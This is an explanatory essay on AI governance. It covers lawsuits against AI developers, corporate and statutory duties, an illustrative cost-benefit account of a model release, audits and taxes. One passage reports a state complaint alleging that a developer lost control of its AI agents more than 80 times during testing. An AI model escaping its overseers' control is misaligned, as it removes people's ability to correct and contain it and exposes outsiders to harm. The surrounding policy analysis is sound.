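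To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and someone who only faces a future catastrophe has not. Dino (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* that the nonprofits argue AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The right to sue over a possible disaster may therefore depend on a few organisations having diverted staff time to deal with AI.

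### Two narrower government suits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show such a loss. He sued OpenAI days after the nonprofits did, under the same law and public nuisance law, as Scripps News reports in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

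Bonta acknowledges that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs, economic growth and better defences against cyberattacks, but argues that outsiders should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Focusing on these external costs makes the weighing easier. A court could ask whether what OpenAI gained by testing without stronger containment was worth the danger to everyone else's computers, without having to decide whether AI as a whole is good for society.

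Claims Journal reports that in September Florida also made a request short of a freeze, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards.

Courts may also have to consider the harm of delay. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit alleging that several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, illegally agreed to slow AI development.

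### A duty that outsiders can't enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. On paper, directors must therefore consider effects on people who never use the product, such as the neighbours of a data centre.

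But those neighbours can't sue if the directors ignore them. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, they would need $10 billion worth of shares to sue.

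Even shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit. Directors meet the requirement if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. They must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't tell them how much weight to give each group or require them to publish a calculation. A company can therefore comply without showing that its products bring society a net benefit.

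State officials have more power over OpenAI because a nonprofit foundation controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. The officials can press OpenAI to keep that promise, but other people still depend on them to do so.

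### Do AI laws require evidence of benefits?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. A developer doesn't have to show that a model's benefits justify those risks.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a court might have considered benefits when deciding what was unreasonable. Later amendments replaced this prohibition with transparency and reporting rules closer to California's, which do not require developers to demonstrate benefits.

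The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to prove or weigh benefits. However, when the European Commission considers adding a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must take account of how likely and how large the benefits are for individuals and society.

The Act comes closest to fully weighing benefit against harm in its rules on police use of live facial recognition in public places. Before using it for one of the few permitted purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned.

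## What a complete account of a deployment decision would contain

The main AI laws don't require developers to add up all the effects of a release, but analysts could do so with existing methods. Suppose a developer has trained a new model and has to decide whether to release it. The developer, the model and all the figures about them are invented. Amounts are in billions of dollars and cover the first year of use.

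### The decision and its baseline

The developer first has to say exactly what it is deciding, because a model does different amounts of good and harm depending on who can use it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat each form of release as a separate option and estimate the harm from misuse as

harm from a form of release = s × harm from public access

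The multiplier s is 1 if anyone can use the model on the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer admits only vetted customers. It can be above 1 if people can download the model, because they can copy it and remove its safeguards. The developer in the example has three options: keep the model for its own staff, offer it to vetted customers, or open it to the public. The figures below are for public release, and a complete account would include figures for each option.

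A complete account compares every option with the same baseline. In its *Green Book* (2026), the UK government tells officials to keep "business as usual" in the final comparison even if it doesn't achieve their aims. For a deployment decision, business as usual means the developer goes on selling its current model and rivals carry on as planned. The new model's value to users is therefore what it adds to the models they would have had anyway. The developer leaves out the cost of training, because it has already spent that money and can't recover it by holding the model back.

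The account should next list the people whose gains and losses count. This developer sells worldwide, so if it counts users in every country, it also has to count harm there.

### Gains, losses and transfers

| Item (invented figures) | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value to users, including what they pay | +40 |
| Benefits to people who don't use the model | +10 |
| Developer's cost of running the model | −15 |
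| Pollution and other data-centre harms | −4 |
| Checking AI output and loss of shared knowledge | −6 |
| Retraining and idle time of displaced workers | −8 |
| **Remainder** | **17** |

The table omits the 22 that users pay the developer and the extra 2 that other electricity customers pay the owners of existing power plants, because both are transfers. The UK government lets analysts either leave transfers out or count them as both benefits and costs. Benefits exceed costs by 17 either way, but the ratio of benefits to costs falls from 1.52 to 1.30 if the 24 in transfers is added to both sides. A developer that quotes such a ratio should say which method it used.

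Benefits and costs also have to meet the same standard of evidence. The outside benefits (10) and the worker costs (8) both come from forecasts. Counting both leaves 17, and excluding both leaves 15. An advocate who counts only the forecast benefits gets 25, and an opponent who counts only the forecast costs gets 7.

A second table shows who gains and who loses, and here the transfers do belong.

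| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Users (40 − 22) | +18 |
| Developer (22 − 15) | +7 |
| People who benefit without using the model | +10 |
| Owners of existing power plants | +2 |
| Other electricity customers | −2 |
| People harmed by data centres | −4 |
| People who check AI output or rely on shared knowledge | −6 |
| Displaced workers | −8 |

If there are 100 million users and 400,000 displaced workers, the average user gains $180 and the average displaced worker loses $20,000. Excluding the electricity transfer, the winners gain 35 and the losers lose 18. The losses would outweigh the gains if a dollar lost counted more than about 1.9 times as much as a dollar gained.

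### What the account leaves unpriced

The account has no figure for cybercrime, lost privacy or the growing power of a few companies. Each needs its own line describing who would be affected and how large the effect would have to be to change the result. Here, any unquantified harm greater than 17 would turn the net gain into a loss.

The added harm from cybercrime could be that large. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a developer releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. They call their inputs illustrative, and the result scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the added harm could be anywhere from about $13 billion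 to $134 billion. If the invented model had similar skills, even the lower figure would use up most of the $17 billion, though the account should also credit the model with any attacks it helps defenders prevent.

### Four verdicts on one release

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 10,000, which is $10 trillion, or the equivalent of a million deaths at $10 million each. The release breaks even when

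probability × 10,000 = 17

The break-even probability is therefore 0.17 percent, or about 1 in 590, counting only the risk that the release adds to the baseline. The calculation uses the threshold method from Circular A-4, which Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) calls breakeven analysis.

| What the account includes | No catastrophic risk | 0.1% risk | 0.3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
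| Benefits and catastrophic risk | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Harms only | −18 | −28 | −48 |
| Everything priced | 17 | 7 | −13 |

A developer that weighs broad benefits against catastrophic risk alone would release the model at any risk below 0.5 percent, even though the model does more harm than good when the risk is between 0.17 and 0.5 percent. A critic who counts only harms would reject the model even if it carried no catastrophic risk.

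The threshold also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If it killed everyone in the United States, the loss would be about 3.3 million on the same scale, and the release would break even at a probability of about 1 in 194,000.

### Which inputs could reverse the decision?

The next table varies the value to users and the cost to workers while keeping everything else the same. It leaves out catastrophic risk.

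| Value to users | Worker costs of 4 | Worker costs of 8 | Worker costs of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 40 | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| 55 | 36 | 32 | 24 |

User value could plausibly fall from 40 to 25, because a small group of users accounted for nearly half the total in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

The two inputs may also move together. A more capable model would probably be worth more to users and displace more workers, in which case the realistic results run from 6 (25 and 4) to 24 (55 and 16). Varying each input separately would give a much wider range, from −6 to 36.

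The UK government also requires officials to correct for optimism by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates. If the developer raised every cost and cut every benefit by 20 percent, only 0.4 of the 17 would remain. This correction is fair if past forecasts have been too optimistic. AI developers have hardly any record of comparing forecasts with results, and they should start one, because until they do, a fixed penalty on benefits would also be a guess.

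Officials also have to calculate switching values, the points where a change in one assumption would reverse the conclusion. In the example, the release stops being worthwhile if user value falls below 23 or worker costs rise above 25. The developer can also use these values after launch. If surveys put user value at 20, it should restrict or withdraw the model unless other figures have improved.

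### Dividing costs that several releases share

Some harms can't be attributed to a single release. Suppose three models run in one data centre that does 12 units of harm a year. Building it and keeping it ready does 6 units, and running each model adds 2. Dropping one model would reduce the harm by only 2 units, so 2 is the right figure for deciding whether to keep that model. But if each model's account includes only its own 2 units, the three accounts add up to 6 and omit the harm from building the data centre and keeping it ready.

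The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is one way to divide the whole amount. Each model's share is the average of what it would add in every order in which the models could have arrived. The first to arrive adds 8 and the others add 2 each, so a model's share is

(8 + 2 + 2) ÷ 3 = 4

The three shares add up to 12, which makes them suitable for taxes and public reports. They are less suitable for decisions, because a developer that dropped a model to avoid 4 of harm would avoid only 2. The decision to build the data centre needs its own account, drawn up before construction, that includes the benefits of all three models. By the time a model is released, much of the harm from construction has already happened.

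Developers can also lose track of risk across successive releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Suppose ten successive releases each add 0.05 percentage points to the chance of the catastrophe with a loss of 10,000, so that each release adds an expected loss of 5. A developer that records the 5 each time can compare it with the value of the release. If it instead describes each model as "not meaningfully riskier than the last" and enters zero, it will have omitted a total expected loss of 50 by the tenth release.

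### Who could prepare and check it?

The developer would have to prepare much of the account, because only it knows what people use the model for, how much electricity each model uses and what went wrong in testing. It also holds the evidence needed to estimate s, which Anterola and colleagues list as how well identity checks work, how often users get around monitoring and safeguards, how often accounts are compromised, and how secure the model is against theft.

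The developer can't complete the account alone, because grid monitors know more about electricity prices, payroll firms about hiring, and software volunteers about the hours they lose to false reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for outsiders to check confidential evidence. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and records of how the company makes decisions, and would interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Directors, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

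One proposal grades audits of AI developers on four levels, according to how much the auditors have to take on trust. The first level matches the best current practice, and the proposal calls for leading developers to reach the second soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Audit findings would lapse when their main assumptions no longer held. The same rule matters for a cost-benefit account, because a new rival model could quickly change the baseline.

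Auditors who rely on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They could therefore test the developer's estimate of catastrophic risk, but not the figures of 40 for user value and 8 for worker costs.

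*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a full account. Assessors using its rubric ask whether a system's good effects outweigh its bad ones, considering who receives them, how they change over time and which were unintended. They also ask whether the system is better than the status quo and the alternatives. The researchers tried the method on a tool that labels business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The trials were encouraging, but each tool has a single purpose, so the method may not work as well for a general-purpose model.

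Checking the whole account takes two kinds of expertise, so an AI regulator could divide the work between two committees, as the European Chemicals Agency does.

### Making developers bear external costs

The developer in the example earns 7 from the release whether or not it reduces the 18 of harm to outsiders. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes could give it a reason to reduce that harm, and could fund oversight and compensation for the people who lose. To correct the developer's incentive, the tax on each unit of a harmful activity should equal the harm that one more unit does to others.

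Taxing a developer for total harm without crediting it for benefits to outsiders is also one-sided accounting. If the government charged the developer the full 18 and nothing else changed, its profit of 7 would become a loss of 11, and it might cancel a release that is worth 17 to society. The developer could raise prices, since users have 18 of surplus, but some of them would leave. Crediting it with the 10 of outside benefits would reduce the loss to 1.

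A tax also works better if the developer can lower its bill by doing less harm. Faivre and Cen compare several activities that governments could tax.

| Taxed activity | What the tax reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or paid access to models | Everyday use | Misses training by developers and may push firms to run their own models |
| Purchases of data-centre computing | Training and use | Companies can avoid it by building their own data centres |
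| Data centres' electricity and water | All computing on the site | Hard to separate AI from other computing |

Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A uniform tax rate on water would reflect harm less accurately, because using a gallon does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one. Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

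The revenue won't reach displaced workers unless the law directs it to them. Some of it could pay for auditing, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. In the United States, fees from tobacco companies already help fund the FDA's regulation of tobacco.

Liability works well for harms that victims can trace and prove. In Choi's model of security breaches, a firm that had to pay for all losses to outsiders would choose the socially best levels of deployment and security spending without a regulator setting either. Real courts would miss some losses, and the largest dangers would still require taxes or safety rules before release.

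Paying compensation could make the Kaldor-Hicks test more than theoretical. The winners in the example could pay the losers in full and still have 17 left. The difficulty is finding the losers. A utility can credit every household's bill, but a worker who wasn't hired may not know that AI was the reason.

The design of a scheme also affects who benefits. Faivre and Cen consider tax credits for AI companies that pay creators for their work. Companies will favour a few large licensing deals if the credit depends on the total amount paid, but will make many small payments if it depends on how many creators they pay.

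### Why rights violations suit taxes badly

Suppose a bank's AI system unlawfully rejects 1,000 loan applicants because of their race, and replacing the system would cost $1 million. A tax of $500 per rejection would cost the bank $500,000, so it would save money by paying the tax and continuing to discriminate.

A higher tax might change the bank's decision, but Faivre and Cen object to the principle as well. Taxing discrimination or loss of privacy suggests that some of it is acceptable if the company pays. Victims' losses may also be so far above any feasible tax that the payment trivialises the harm.

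A complete account should treat rights such as freedom from discrimination as limits on what the developer may do, which a net benefit can't override. If a bank's system rejects loan applicants because of discrimination, they can still receive damages, but a court should also order the bank to stop. Regulators can require the developer to test for discrimination, correct any it finds and give people a way to appeal. They can't ban every system that might ever discriminate, because no lender, human or machine, could meet that standard.

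### False precision, delay and manipulation

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, because the method doesn't handle public goods or unquantifiable harms well. The paper discusses alternatives such as robust decision making, in which analysts test each option in many possible futures, but adds that these methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

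The two approaches can be combined. In the table that varies user value and worker costs, the release comes out positive in eight of the nine cases. Adding a 0.1 percent chance of the catastrophe, a loss of 10,000, reduces this to five. The nine cases aren't equally likely, so five out of nine is not a probability, but it shows that the case for release is fragile. Readers couldn't see this if the developer published only the figure of 17.

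A full account also takes time, and delaying a release worth $17 billion a year by two weeks loses about $650 million. The delay is still worthwhile if it gives the developer at least a 5 percent chance of stopping a release that would lose $13 billion, as this one would if the risk of catastrophe were 0.3 percent. The developer could do much of the work during safety testing, which might shorten the delay. Minor updates need much less analysis, and the UK government tells officials to match their effort to a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk.

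A large company can easily afford a $5 million study, but requiring one could close a start-up. Regulators could exempt firms that build small products on someone else's model and let them rely on the model developer's account. The exemption should depend on the danger as well as the firm's size, because a small firm can release a powerful model for anyone to download. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes would burden small firms less than many new AI rules would, since every firm already has a system for paying tax. They also warn that firms may restructure to stay below a threshold.

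Manipulation is harder to prevent. A developer that chooses the inputs can reach almost any answer without making an arithmetic mistake, and so could a hostile regulator. An AI company also has far more money and expertise to lobby over the rules than thousands of people who each lose a little. It would help if the developer committed to its methods before seeing the results, published the calculations so that others could change the inputs, and included estimates from the groups that expect to lose. A year later, an outside body could compare the forecast with what happened, and developers that are repeatedly too optimistic would face a larger correction next time.

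### When a list is better than a total

A short list of unpriced costs is more useful than a total when the largest item cannot be credibly estimated. If added cybercrime could cost anywhere from $13 billion to $134 billion, and everything else comes to $17 billion, the total would mostly reflect a guess about cybercrime. A list is also enough when one option is better on every item, since pricing the items could not change the choice. Rights violations also belong on a list, because they should not be offset against benefits.

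The list has to include unpriced benefits as well as costs, in more detail than "cyber risks remain". For the invented model, the entry on cybercrime might read: "Losses could exceed the priced net benefit of 17. They would fall mainly on companies and households that don't use the model. Their size depends on how often criminals get past identity checks and safeguards, which outside auditors will test every month. If the added losses appear likely to exceed $10 billion a year, we will limit access to vetted customers."
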